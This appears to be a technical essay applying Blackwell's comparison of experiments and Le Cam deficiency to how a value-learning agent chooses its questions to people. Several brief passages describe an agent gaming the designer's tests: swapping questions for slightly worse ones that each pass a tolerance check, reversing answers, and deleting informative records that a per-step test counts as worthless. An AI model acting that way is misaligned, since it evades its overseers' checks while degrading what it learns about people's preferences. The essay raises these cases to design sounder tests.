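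Some cases don't need software. When a question has as many possible answers as θ has values, there is usually only one candidate for $K$. If we try to produce the emphatic question (90% correct) from the casual one (80% correct), the equations force

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac76 & -\tfrac16 \\ -\tfrac16 & \tfrac76 \end{pmatrix},$$

and nobody can keep an answer seven sixths of the time. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives a general condition for experiments of this shape.

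A quick check can rule out some garblings. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies what happens when $K$ may contain negative numbers. The equation then has a solution exactly when every weighted sum of rows that cancels to zero in $P$ also cancels in $Q$. If this condition fails, no noise matrix exists either. This is why asking the child's father was not a garbling of asking its mother: her table has identical rows for BB and BD, and his doesn't. Passing the check doesn't prove that one query garbles another, since the casual and emphatic questions pass it in both directions, although only one of them is a garbling of the other.

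### A shortcut for two values of θ

When θ has only two values, a posterior is a single number $q$, the probability that the person prefers A. The designer can then compare distributions of $q$ and never look for $K$. Start from any prior that rules nothing out, such as an even one, and compute for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1

$$I(t) = \int_0^t F(s)\,ds = E\big[\max(t-q,\,0)\big],$$

where $F(s)$ is the probability that the posterior is at most $s$. $P$ ranks above $Q$, or equal to it, exactly when $I_P(t) \ge I_Q(t)$ at every threshold.

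In the example, the version with a "not sure" option gives posteriors of 6/7, 1/2 and 1/7, with probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. The forced choice gives posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4, each with probability 0.5.

| Threshold $t$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(t)$ with "not sure" allowed | 0.0375 | 0.125 | 0.2875 |
| $I(t)$ with a forced choice | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The curves bend only at the posteriors, so it is enough to compare them there, and the first version is never lower. Each threshold $t$ also represents a decision in which the agent may act or do nothing, and acting gains $t$ if the person prefers B and loses $1-t$ if they prefer A. $I(t)$ is the agent's expected gain if it chooses well. The tie at 0.5 means that the "not sure" option adds nothing when the two mistakes are equally bad, but helps when one is worse than the other.

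*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) describes the two-value case in terms of error rates. For any rule that guesses θ from the answers to $Q$, there must be a rule using the answers to $P$ that mistakes A-supporters for B-supporters no more often, and B-supporters for A-supporters no more often.

### Where the tables come from

Suppose two questions are equally good, each identifying a person's preference correctly 90% of the time. A designer tries each on 100 people who prefer A and 100 who prefer B. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 3 percentage points, so the first question might be right for 91% of the people who prefer A and 88% of those who prefer B, and the second for 88% and 91%. Neither estimated table is a garbling of the other, so the test classifies two equivalent questions as unranked.

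With more values of θ, even a coin toss can fail the test, although in theory it is a garbling of every question. Suppose the designer measures the coin's "banker" rate separately for the four pairs of parents' views and finds 52%, 47%, 50% and 55%. No garbling of the mother's answer matches these figures, because her answers are the same in the first two cases and any garbling of them would give both cases the same rate.

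A yes-or-no test can't tell such near misses from real failures, as Rauh and colleagues note. They recommend a measure due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, the *deficiency* of $P$ relative to $Q$:

$$\delta(P,Q) = \min_K \max_\theta\; \tfrac12 \sum_k \big|(PK)_{\theta k} - Q_{\theta k}\big|.$$

The deficiency $\delta(P,Q)$ is the error that remains, at the worst value of θ, after the best attempt to imitate $Q$ using $P$. A linear programme can compute it too, and it is zero when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) explains that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, someone who has $P$ instead of $Q$ never loses more than $\delta(P,Q)$. According to van Rooyen, Le Cam introduced deficiency to obtain bounds of this kind. The casual question has a deficiency of 0.1 relative to the emphatic one, and an agent that has to deliver A or B loses exactly that much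 by asking casually. In the two examples of sampling error, the deficiencies are below 0.03, so a designer who tolerates errors of that size would get the right verdict.

However, tolerances add up. If a first question imitates a second to within 0.03, and the second imitates a third to within 0.03, the first may imitate the third only to within 0.06. An agent could swap its questions for slightly worse ones ten times, pass the test each time, and lose 0.3 in total. The designer should therefore compare each new question with the original.

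To fill in a row of the table, someone has to know what the people in that row prefer without relying on their answers. Suppose 66% of people say "A". It could be that 70% prefer A and people answer correctly nine times out of ten, or that 30% prefer A and people say the opposite of what they want nine times out of ten. Both explanations predict 66%, so collecting more answers won't distinguish them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that infers people's preferences and their habits of behaviour together, from the same data, can always settle on degenerate explanations if it favours simple ones. Shah and colleagues learned the two in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

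It is safer for the designer to estimate the tables from people whose preferences are already clear, for example from long interviews or from what they do when the choice matters to them. The agent could supply the tables, since it needs a model of people anyway, but the test would then inherit every mistake in that model. An agent with the face-value rule, for example, would supply a perfect table even for the randomising robot. Less extreme models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward function, and a better model to smaller ones.

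### The five ways of asking, ranked

If the tables are correct, the test gives a definite result for the list in *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*. Let θ be the preference before any robot interferes.

| Option | Chance of hearing "A" from those who prefer A / B | Noise that produces it from the emphatic answer | Deficiency relative to the emphatic question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask emphatically | 0.9 / 0.1 | None | 0 |
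| Rewire to the opposite | 0.1 / 0.9 | Swap the labels | 0 |
| Ask casually | 0.8 / 0.2 | Flip one answer in eight | 0.1 |
| Rewire at random | 0.5 / 0.5 | Replace each answer with a coin toss | 0.4 |
| Don't ask | 0 / 0 | Replace each answer with a blank | 0.4 |

Every option is a garbling of the emphatic question, so the order happens to be complete here. The coin ranks the same as silence, although it passed the unbiasedness test with an even prior.

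The order doesn't rule out reversing people's answers, even when the robot sometimes mispredicts them. Suppose it predicts correctly only 95% of the time. People who prefer A then say "A" with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. The answers are right 86% of the time when read in reverse, so the order ranks this robot above a polite casual question. Ruling out reversal requires a further constraint on what the agent may do to the answers.

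Reversal is harmless to the learner only if the learner knows when it happened. If a robot tosses a fair coin and reverses the answer on heads, a learner who sees the toss loses no information. A learner who doesn't see it hears "A" with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½ whatever the person prefers, so the answer carries no information about the preference. Before filling in the table, a designer therefore has to decide whether the learner's record includes the result of the toss.

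### Ranking kinds of feedback

Designers also choose between whole kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations of a task or comparisons between clips of behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, rank these by which reward functions they leave indistinguishable. They treat a source of data as a function $f$, where $f(R)$ is everything the learner would see, given unlimited data, if $R$ were the true reward function. A source $f$ is *no more ambiguous* than a source $g$ if

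$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \qquad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

In words, $g$ never separates two reward functions that $f$ leaves together.

Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with mistakes can be more informative than comparisons without them. Under Boltzmann noise, a person picks the better of two clips with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the clips' total rewards and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better clip 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% of the time when it leads by two, so the error rate over many repetitions reveals how much better the clip is. They prove that such comparisons determine the rewards of all transitions (steps from one state to another) that can occur, while comparisons by a person who never errs reveal only the order of the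 clips.

Knowing the order of the outcomes may not be enough to choose correctly when one option is a gamble. Say the outcomes X, Y and Z are worth 0, 1 and 3 under one reward function and 0, 2 and 3 under another. Error-free comparisons between outcomes give the same ranking for both. But an even gamble between X and Z is worth 1.5, which is more than Y is worth under the first reward function and less than Y is worth under the second.

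A similar result holds for demonstrations. A demonstrator who always acts optimally behaves the same way whether the best action leads by one point or by ten. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses an action less often the worse it is, also reveals the size of the lead, so these demonstrations are less ambiguous. Optimal demonstrations are still enough if the agent only needs an optimal policy for the same environment.

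The ranking is a special case of Blackwell's order. Let θ be the reward function $R$. With unlimited data, the learner sees $f(R)$ for certain, so row $R$ of the table for $f$ has a 1 in column $f(R)$ and zeros elsewhere.

- Suppose $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$. Then each possible observation from $f$ goes with exactly one observation from $g$. The matrix $K$ that translates one into the other contains only ones and zeros, and it turns the table for $f$ into the table for $g$. So $g$ is a garbling of $f$.
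- Suppose instead that $g$ is a garbling of $f$. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two reward functions have the same row in the table for $f$. Applying $K$ to identical rows gives identical rows, so $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$.

In this sense the case is noiseless even when people make mistakes, because with unlimited data the learner also observes the exact rates of those mistakes.

A limited budget can change the ranking. If one clip always leads by exactly one point and θ is which clip that is, a single answer from someone who never errs identifies θ, while a single Boltzmann answer is right 73% of the time, so the error-free comparison ranks higher. The advantage of noisy comparisons also depends on the form of the noise. A person who picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however far apart the clips are, reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave the ranking of small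 data sets to future work.

They also prove that when each of two sources distinguishes between some reward functions that the other does not, using both is strictly better than using either alone. A query policy usually combines several sources, and testing them separately can give badly wrong results.

### Treating a whole policy as one experiment

An adaptive policy chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. To test it, one can treat the complete history $h_n = a_1o_1\ldots a_no_n$ as a single answer. Its probability under a policy $\pi$, for a person with a given θ, is

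$$P_\theta(h_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\; \Pr(o_i \mid \theta,\, h_{i-1}a_i).$$

The first factor is the agent's choice of question and the second is the person's reply. Each complete history gets a column in the table, and the linear programme works as before.

The noise matrix can be very large. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 possible histories, so a matrix between two such policies has about a million entries. Merging histories that lead to the same posterior loses no information and often makes the matrix much smaller.

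Checking the questions one at a time gives wrong results, though it would take less computation. Suppose an answer of 0 means a preference for A and 1 means a preference for B. The first answer is a random bit $r$, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second is θ XOR $r$, which equals $r$ if θ is 0 and the opposite of $r$ if θ is 1.

| | 0 then 0 | 0 then 1 | 1 then 0 | 1 then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
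| θ = 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| θ = 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Each answer on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever θ is, so a test of single steps would treat this policy as equivalent to two coin tosses. But the two answers together reveal θ completely, because they match if the person prefers A and differ if the person prefers B. An agent could also exploit the test to destroy everything it had learned, by deleting from its records the bit $r$, which the test would count as worthless. The robot that reverses answers on heads has the same structure, with the coin as $r$.

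*When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) defines two signals as *complements* if, in every decision problem, each is worth at least as much to someone who has the other as to someone who doesn't. An enemy's encrypted messages and the code that deciphers them are an example. Signals that are informative on their own can also be complements. In another of the paper's examples, one analyst learns whether a company's lead engineer is leaving to found a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's technology is likely to work. A departure is bad news if the technology is promising, because the competitor will have it, but good news if the technology is likely to fail.

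Testing one step at a time can also overrate a policy. Suppose one agent asks the emphatic question three times in a minute, and the person repeats the first answer each time. Another agent asks three different questions and gets answers that are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Each of the first agent's questions ranks above each of the second's. But the repeated answer is right 90% of the time, while the majority of the three different answers is right about 94% of the time.

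For the same reason, a ranking can change with what the agent already knows. Learning $r$ alone is useless, but an agent that knows θ XOR $r$ gains more from learning $r$ than from asking the emphatic question. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) identified when one signal is at least as good as another regardless of what else the decision maker can see. Every realisation of the better signal must either reveal θ or determine what the other signal would have been. The emphatic question doesn't meet this standard against the casual one, because the emphatic answer doesn't determine what the casual answer would have been.

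### When the agent acts between questions

A table of complete histories is the right object to use if the agent asks all its questions before acting. If it can act between questions, the order in which information arrives matters, and Greenshtein (1996), in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, showed that even comparing the records so far at every stage isn't enough.

*Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) has a version of his example that fits the choice between A and B. An agent is 80% sure that a person prefers A. Delivering A scores 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. Delivering B scores 1 if the person prefers B and 0.9 if they prefer A, so the agent should deliver A only if it is at least 10/11 sure that the person prefers A. The agent has two questions with independent errors, a good one that gets a correct answer 3/4 of the time and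 a poor one that gets a correct answer 2/3 of the time. It can ask one today and the other tomorrow, but waiting until tomorrow lowers its score by a small amount $c$, below about 0.02.

Only two answers of "A" justify delivering A at the end, because they raise the probability to 24/25 and every other combination leaves it at 6/7 or less. If today's answer is "B", the agent can deliver B at once. If it is "A", the agent does best to wait. The final choice depends only on the pair of answers, so it is the same whichever question comes first. What differs is the chance of having to wait:

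$$\text{good question first: } 0.8 \times \tfrac34 + 0.2 \times \tfrac14 = 0.65, \qquad \text{poor question first: } 0.8 \times \tfrac23 + 0.2 \times \tfrac13 = 0.6.$$

The agent does better by asking the poor question first. Yet asking the good question first gives a better record after one day and an equally good one after two, so its record is at least as good at every stage of the comparison.

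Greenshtein's own criterion is stricter. Someone who sees one sequence of answers must be able to simulate the other, producing each simulated answer from the answers seen so far and never revising it. He proved that this is possible exactly when the first sequence is at least as good in every sequential problem. Whitmeyer and Williams call the condition "relatively impenetrable" because it can't be checked separately for each period. They prove that one sequence stays at least as good as another, whatever else the agent can see, exactly when it meets the standard of Brooks and colleagues in every period, so that standard can be checked one period at a time.

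A weaker condition is enough if the agent faces the same decision in every period and adds up the scores. Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, turn each sequence into a single experiment by picking a period at random, with probability equal to the agent's weight on it, and reporting everything known by then. Suppose two periods have equal weight. One source reveals nothing in the first period and reveals θ in the second. The other gives an answer in the first period that is correct with probability 7/12, and adds nothing in the second. The first source becomes an experiment that reveals θ half the time and nothing otherwise. The resulting posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of those from the second source, so the delay is worth accepting in every such problem.

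In all of these results, the agent's actions have no effect on the answers it receives. Renou and Venel also treat the case where actions do affect the answers, which is the usual case for a value learner. This case is harder because an agent imitating another source acts on simulated answers, and those actions change the real answers that come next. The same noise matrices must therefore account for both the imitation and its effect on later answers. The test becomes a search for self-consistent matrices, repeated for every way in which actions might influence the answers. Renou and Venel leave open whether a smaller set of cases would be enough.

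One simple case has a known solution. In it, the same news arrives today, tomorrow or never, and an action taken today affects the chance that it arrives tomorrow. Suppose the two days count equally, and the action is whether to send a reminder. With one method of asking, a person replies today with probability 0.4, and tomorrow with probability 0.4 after a reminder or 0.1 without one. With a second method, the probabilities are 0.3 for today, and 0.5 for tomorrow after a reminder or 0.2 without one. A reply today helps on both days and a reply tomorrow on only one, so each method's score is today's probability plus half of tomorrow's. The first method scores 0.6 with a reminder and 0.45 without, and the second scores 0.55 and 0.4. The first method ranks higher because its score is higher whether or not a reminder is sent.

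## Choosing between queries that the Blackwell order leaves unranked

Two questions are often unranked, meaning that neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose we fill in the tables for two questions by drawing every free probability uniformly between 0 and 1. With two values of θ and two answers, the chance that the questions are unranked is one third. With three values of θ and two answers, it is practically certain that they are. Each table then has three free probabilities, so it is a point in a cube. The two-answer garblings of a question form a flat two-dimensional region inside that cube, and a second random point has no chance of landing on it.

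### A worked pair

Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer A or B. People answer Query 1 correctly 80% of the time. Query 2 is a question to which people who prefer A say "yes" half the time and people who prefer B never do. With a row for each preference, the tables are

$$Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

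Query 1 moves the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. Query 2 moves it to 1 after a "yes", which comes a quarter of the time, and to 1/3 after a "no". One query's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of the other's only if averaging them can produce each of the other's. Query 1's posteriors can't average to 1, because both are lower, and Query 2's can't average to 0.2, because both are higher, so neither set is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

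| What the answer is for | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the preference (1 if right) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Act on A or do nothing (gain 1 if right, lose 9 if wrong) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Act on B or do nothing (gain 1 if right, lose 3 if wrong) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.278 | 0.311 |

In the second row, the agent must be more than 90% sure of A before acting, and Query 1 never makes it that sure. If the loss from wrongly acting on A is $c$ instead of 9, Query 1 is better when $c$ is between 0.25 and 1.5, and Query 2 is better when $c$ is above 1.5. Below 0.25, neither query is useful, because the agent would act on A whatever the answer.

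### What a single score assumes

Designers usually rank such queries by giving each one a number. The most common choice is mutual information, the average fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a probability $q$ the entropy is $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, which is 1 bit at an even prior. After Query 1, the entropy is 0.722 bits whichever answer comes, a fall of 0.278. After Query 2, it is 0 a quarter of the time and 0.918 bits otherwise, an average fall of 0.311.

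A score ranks every pair of queries, but it measures their usefulness for only one of the decision problems that Blackwell's theorem covers. Mutual information measures how much a query helps an agent that reports a probability and earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. If the agent instead loses the square of its error, the ranking reverses, with an average loss of 0.160 for Query 1 and 0.167 for Query 2. The score also depends on the prior. For an agent that starts out 80% sure of A, Query 1 carries 0.182 bits and Query 2 carries 0.171.

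The expected value of information uses the actual decision instead. It is the expected payoff with the answer minus the expected payoff without it. For the plain guess, this is 0.30 for Query 1 and 0.25 for Query 2. It is the right criterion for a designer who knows the prior, the available actions and their payoffs. But designers of value learners seldom know the payoffs, and if the agent fills them in from its own provisional values, any errors in those values carry over into the score.

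At a minimum, a score should never go down when the information improves. Some plausible scores fail this requirement. One is the probability that the agent ends up at least 80% sure of A, which is ½ with Query 1. If a follow-up question then splits the posterior of 0.8 into 1 and 0.6 with equal probability, the agent has more information, but the score drops to ¼.

*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) gives a test for whether a smooth score respects the Blackwell order everywhere. To pass, the score must never rise when one answer is replaced with another a tiny fraction of the time, whatever θ is. This must hold for every table and pair of answers, and relabelling an answer or splitting it into two copies must leave the score unchanged. A score that averages some function of the posterior passes exactly when that function is convex. Mutual information passes.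 The 80% rule isn't smooth, but it also fails to respect the order, because its function jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.8 and so isn't convex.

### Choosing preference queries for language models

Active preference learning, where a system chooses which pairs of responses to have labelled, routinely uses scores of this kind. *CoAct* (2026) describes the usual rules: picking prompts at random, picking those on which the language model's own output is most uncertain (predictive entropy), picking those where the system is least sure which response would win (preference certainty), and filtering by entropy and then by preference certainty. Other methods use criteria from classical experimental design, such as reducing the overall uncertainty about a model's parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria don't suit comparisons, and report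 that two algorithms designed for comparisons need fewer labels.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares selection rules on a large scale. Thirty open-weight models responded to each prompt, a rule selected two of the responses, and a language model judged between them in place of a human. The researchers used each rule's data to train two models from the same starting model, which has 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and trained the other as a reward model, which predicts which response is better. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

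| How the rule chooses a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always one small and one large model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the middle column and 0.02 in the last one as noise. Choosing the most uncertain comparison was therefore clearly worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and about equal to it for the reward model. With the two rules that select for quality gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs. DeltaQwen, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no judge because it assumes the larger model's response is better. It came first for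 one use and last for the other, so the better source of data depends on the use.

DPO trains on the responses themselves, so a rule that selects a pair to ask about also selects what the model will imitate. A comparison between two equally good answers may reveal a lot about the judge and still be poor training material, so these results don't show that information is harmful.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no such gains from active selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, which kept generating new pairs of responses as they learned. Their rule selected the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implied difference in reward. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, it had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20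 times as long. It did help in one fragile case, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness. Under one judge, that model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs, with wide variation between runs, but barely changed with selected pairs. All the responses came from the model in training, whereas Melikidze and colleagues drew on thirty models, which may explain why only they found such gains from looking for large gaps. Oh and colleagues tested a single active rule, and neither group used human judges in these experiments.

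### How badly each query imitates the other

A designer who doesn't want to commit to one decision can ask how much is at stake in choosing wrongly. Le Cam's deficiency gives an answer even for experiments that Blackwell's order can't compare, as Mariucci explains in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016). For the worked pair it can be found by hand:

- To imitate Query 2 with Query 1, say "yes" after half of the "A" answers. This gives "yes" rates of 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0, so the deficiency is 0.1.
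- To imitate Query 1 with Query 2, report "A" after every "yes" and after a third of the "no" answers. This gives rates of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, so the deficiency is about 0.133.

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, choosing Query 1 over Query 2 therefore lowers an agent's expected payoff by at most 0.1, and choosing Query 2 over Query 1 lowers it by at most 0.133. The plain guess reaches both limits, at different priors. An agent that is initially 20% sure of A guesses correctly 90% of the time with Query 2 and 80% with Query 1. An agent that is initially two-thirds sure of A guesses correctly 80% of the time with Query 1 and 67% with Query 2, which is no better than guessing A without asking.

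On this measure Query 1 is slightly safer, but its advantage depends on limited stakes. When acting on A can gain 1 or lose 9, payoffs range over 10 points, so both limits grow tenfold and become too loose to be useful. *Complementary Information Sources* points out that fixing the prior gives a different measure, which weights the errors by that prior. With an even prior, the two figures fall to 0.0625 and 0.1.

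### Weighted garbling

Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, relax the garbling condition itself. Before adding noise, one may multiply the probability of each answer to $P$ by a weight, as long as the weight doesn't depend on θ and every row still adds up to 1:

$$Q_{\theta k} = \sum_j \gamma_j\, P_{\theta j}\, K_{jk}, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0.$$

The *size* of the weighted garbling is the smallest value that the largest weight can take. A weighted garbling of size 1 is an ordinary garbling. Kim and Obara prove that if the size is $\beta$, $P$ adds at least $1/\beta$ as much value as $Q$ in every decision problem.

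Suppose half of people skip a question, whatever they prefer, and the rest answer it correctly. The emphatic question, which everyone answers and 90% answer correctly, is not a garbling of this skipped question, because a plain guess succeeds 90% of the time with the emphatic question and 75% with the skipped one. But it is a weighted garbling. If each real answer has a weight of 1.6 and each skip a weight of 0.4, real answers make up 80% of the total, and replacing the skips with coin tosses gives a record that is right 90% of the time. The size is 1.6, so the skipped question is always worth at least 1/1.6, or 62.5%, as much as the emphatic one. The plain guess attains that minimum, since its gain over not asking is 0.25 with the skipped question and 0.40 with the emphatic one.

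The order suits an agent that can wait for a good answer. Kim and Obara give the analogy of an employer choosing between two sets of interview questions for a large pool of applicants. When the pool is large enough, the higher-ranked set leads to a better hire, even if it often reveals nothing about an individual applicant.

When θ has two values, checking the order only requires comparing the most extreme posteriors. The skipped question's posteriors range from 0 to 1, which contains the emphatic question's range of 0.1 to 0.9. For the worked pair, the ranges are 0.2 to 0.8 and 1/3 to 1, and neither contains the other, so the pair stays unranked. No positive fraction could be guaranteed either, since each query is worthless in one of the two bets in the table above.

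### Orders for restricted classes of decisions

Another approach is to ignore decisions that the agent will never face. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, characterises the order that ranks one experiment above another when it is at least as good in every decision between two actions. When θ has three possible values, this order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's. Suppose a person is equally likely to want A, B or C. One question has a 50% chance of revealing which option the person wants, and otherwise reveals nothing. Another always rules out one of the two unwanted options, chosen at random.

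| Task | Reveals the choice half the time | Rules out one option |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the person wants A | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Drop one option that the person doesn't want | 5/6 | 1 |

The tables for these two questions come from Bertschinger and Rauh (2013). *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* proves that the first question is at least as good as the second for every choice between two actions. The second task involves three actions, and for that task the order ranks the wrong question higher.

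The statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an order for cases where the values of θ have a natural sequence, such as how strongly someone favours A, and higher actions suit higher values. Cheng and Kim explain it in terms of garbling, where the noise may depend on θ but must be more likely to push answers up when θ is low. Such noise can only weaken the link between θ and the answer. But Chen notes that all these orders coincide with Blackwell's when θ has only two values, so none of them can rank Query 1 and Query 2.

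### Asking many times

Two questions that are unranked when asked once can become ranked when asked repeatedly. The table returns to the skipped question and the emphatic one. For each, it shows the chance that an agent with an even prior guesses wrong after asking $n$ people who share a preference and answer independently.

| Times asked | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the time | 0.25 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
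| Right 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.0086 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.00089 | 0.00089 |

The skipped question either makes the agent certain or leaves its beliefs unchanged, so its curve $I(t)$ consists of two straight lines that meet at ½. Any rival's curve is convex, so if it is no higher at ½, it is no higher anywhere. Therefore, whenever the skipped question gives the better guess from an even prior, it is better for every decision. This happens at six repetitions, at eight, and at every number from ten on, but not at seven or nine.

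Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, found when this happens for two values of θ. For each $t > 0$ other than 1, the Rényi divergence of an experiment is

$$R_t(A\,\|\,B) = \frac{1}{t-1}\log_2 \sum_j P_{Aj}^{\,t}\, P_{Bj}^{\,1-t},$$

with the value at $t=1$ defined as a limit. It measures how far the answers of people who prefer A differ from those of people who prefer B, and a larger $t$ gives more weight to the answers that most strongly favour A. If $P$ has higher divergences than $Q$ for every $t$ and in both directions, then $P$ ranks above $Q$ for all large enough samples. The converse holds too. The theorem leaves out borderline cases where the most convincing answers to the two questions are equally convincing.

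The converse is easier to prove. Divergences add up over independent repetitions, so repeating both questions the same number of times never changes which has the higher divergence. Each divergence also corresponds to the value of some decision problem, so a question that ranks higher after many repetitions must have higher divergences for a single answer too. For questions of the skipped type, Mu and colleagues showed that checking $t = ½$ is enough, confirming a conjecture by Yaron Azrieli. Here the skipped question's divergence at $t = ½$ is 2 bits and the emphatic question's is 1.47, so the skipped question ranks higher in large samples, even though a single answer to it has lower mutual information (0.5 bits, compared with 0.531 for the emphatic question).

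Asking Query 1 and Query 2 repeatedly, $n$ times each, still leaves them unranked. A single "yes" to Query 2 makes the agent certain of A, which no number of answers to Query 1 can do. But $n$ answers of "B" to Query 1 make the odds $4^n$ to 1 in favour of B, while $n$ answers of "no" to Query 2 make them only $2^n$ to 1. So for every $n$, neither query's range of posteriors contains the other's.

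Comparing unequal numbers of questions is more useful. Suppose the agent asks Query 2 twice, reports "A" if it hears at least one "yes", and otherwise reports "A" one time in five. If the person prefers A, the report is "A" with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, and if the person prefers B, with probability 0.2. Query 1 has the same probabilities, so two runs of Query 2 are at least as good as one run of Query 1 for every purpose. No number of runs of Query 1 can replace one run of Query 2. Mu and colleagues define the *dominance ratio* as the largest number of runs of one experiment that a single run of another can replace on average in large samples. It is ½ for Query 2 relative to Query 1. If Query 2 costs less than half as much to ask, the designer can choose it without knowing how the answers will be used.

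Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proposed a looser criterion that lets the required number of repetitions depend on the decision. They give each experiment an index, roughly the factor by which each further question multiplies the chance of a wrong guess. The index is 0.8 for Query 1 and 0.5 for Query 2, so with enough repetitions Query 2 is better for any decision with finitely many actions. For the plain guess from an even prior, two questions are enough. The guess is then right 87.5% of the time with Query 2 and still 80% with Query 1.

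### Repetition with three or more values of θ

Mu and colleagues extended their necessary conditions to more than two values of θ and conjectured that these were also sufficient. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, proved a slightly different version, which also requires strict inequalities in certain limiting cases. Haapasalo (2026), in *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments*, extended the result to answers on a continuous scale. The original conjecture is false. Liu found a counterexample with three values of θ and two answers, and checked it by computer:

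$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac15 & \tfrac45 \\ \tfrac45 & \tfrac15 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac25 & \tfrac35 \\ \tfrac{11}{15} & \tfrac{4}{15} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair meets all the conditions in the conjecture, but $n$ runs of $P$ never rank above $n$ runs of $Q$. To see why, divide the probability of each possible record under the second and third values of θ by its probability under the first, and call the results $r_1$ and $r_2$.

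1. For $P$, one answer has ratios 2/5 and 8/5 and the other has 8/5 and 2/5. Their product is 16/25 in both cases, so every record of $n$ answers lies on the curve $r_1r_2 = (16/25)^n$.
2. If $Q$'s records were garblings of $P$'s, the ratios of each of $Q$'s records would be an average of points on this curve.
3. When all $n$ answers to $Q$ are the second one, the ratios are $(6/5)^n$ and $(8/15)^n$. Their product is also $(16/25)^n$, so this point lies on the curve too.
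4. The curve bends, so a point on it can't be an average of other points on it. $P$ would therefore need a record with exactly the same ratios. But $r_1$ for $P$ is always a power of 2 divided by $5^n$, and $6^n$ is never a power of 2.

The counterexample doesn't contradict Farooq and colleagues, because their extra conditions rule out ties like the one in the third step.

### Two queries with no least informative query above both

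A designer who can't choose between two questions might look for the smallest improvement that covers both. When θ has two values, there always is one. For the worked pair it is a question with three answers, which we can label "certainly A", "probably A" and "probably B":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Merging this question's first two answers gives Query 1, and merging its last two gives Query 2. Every question that ranks above both queries ranks at least as high as this one.

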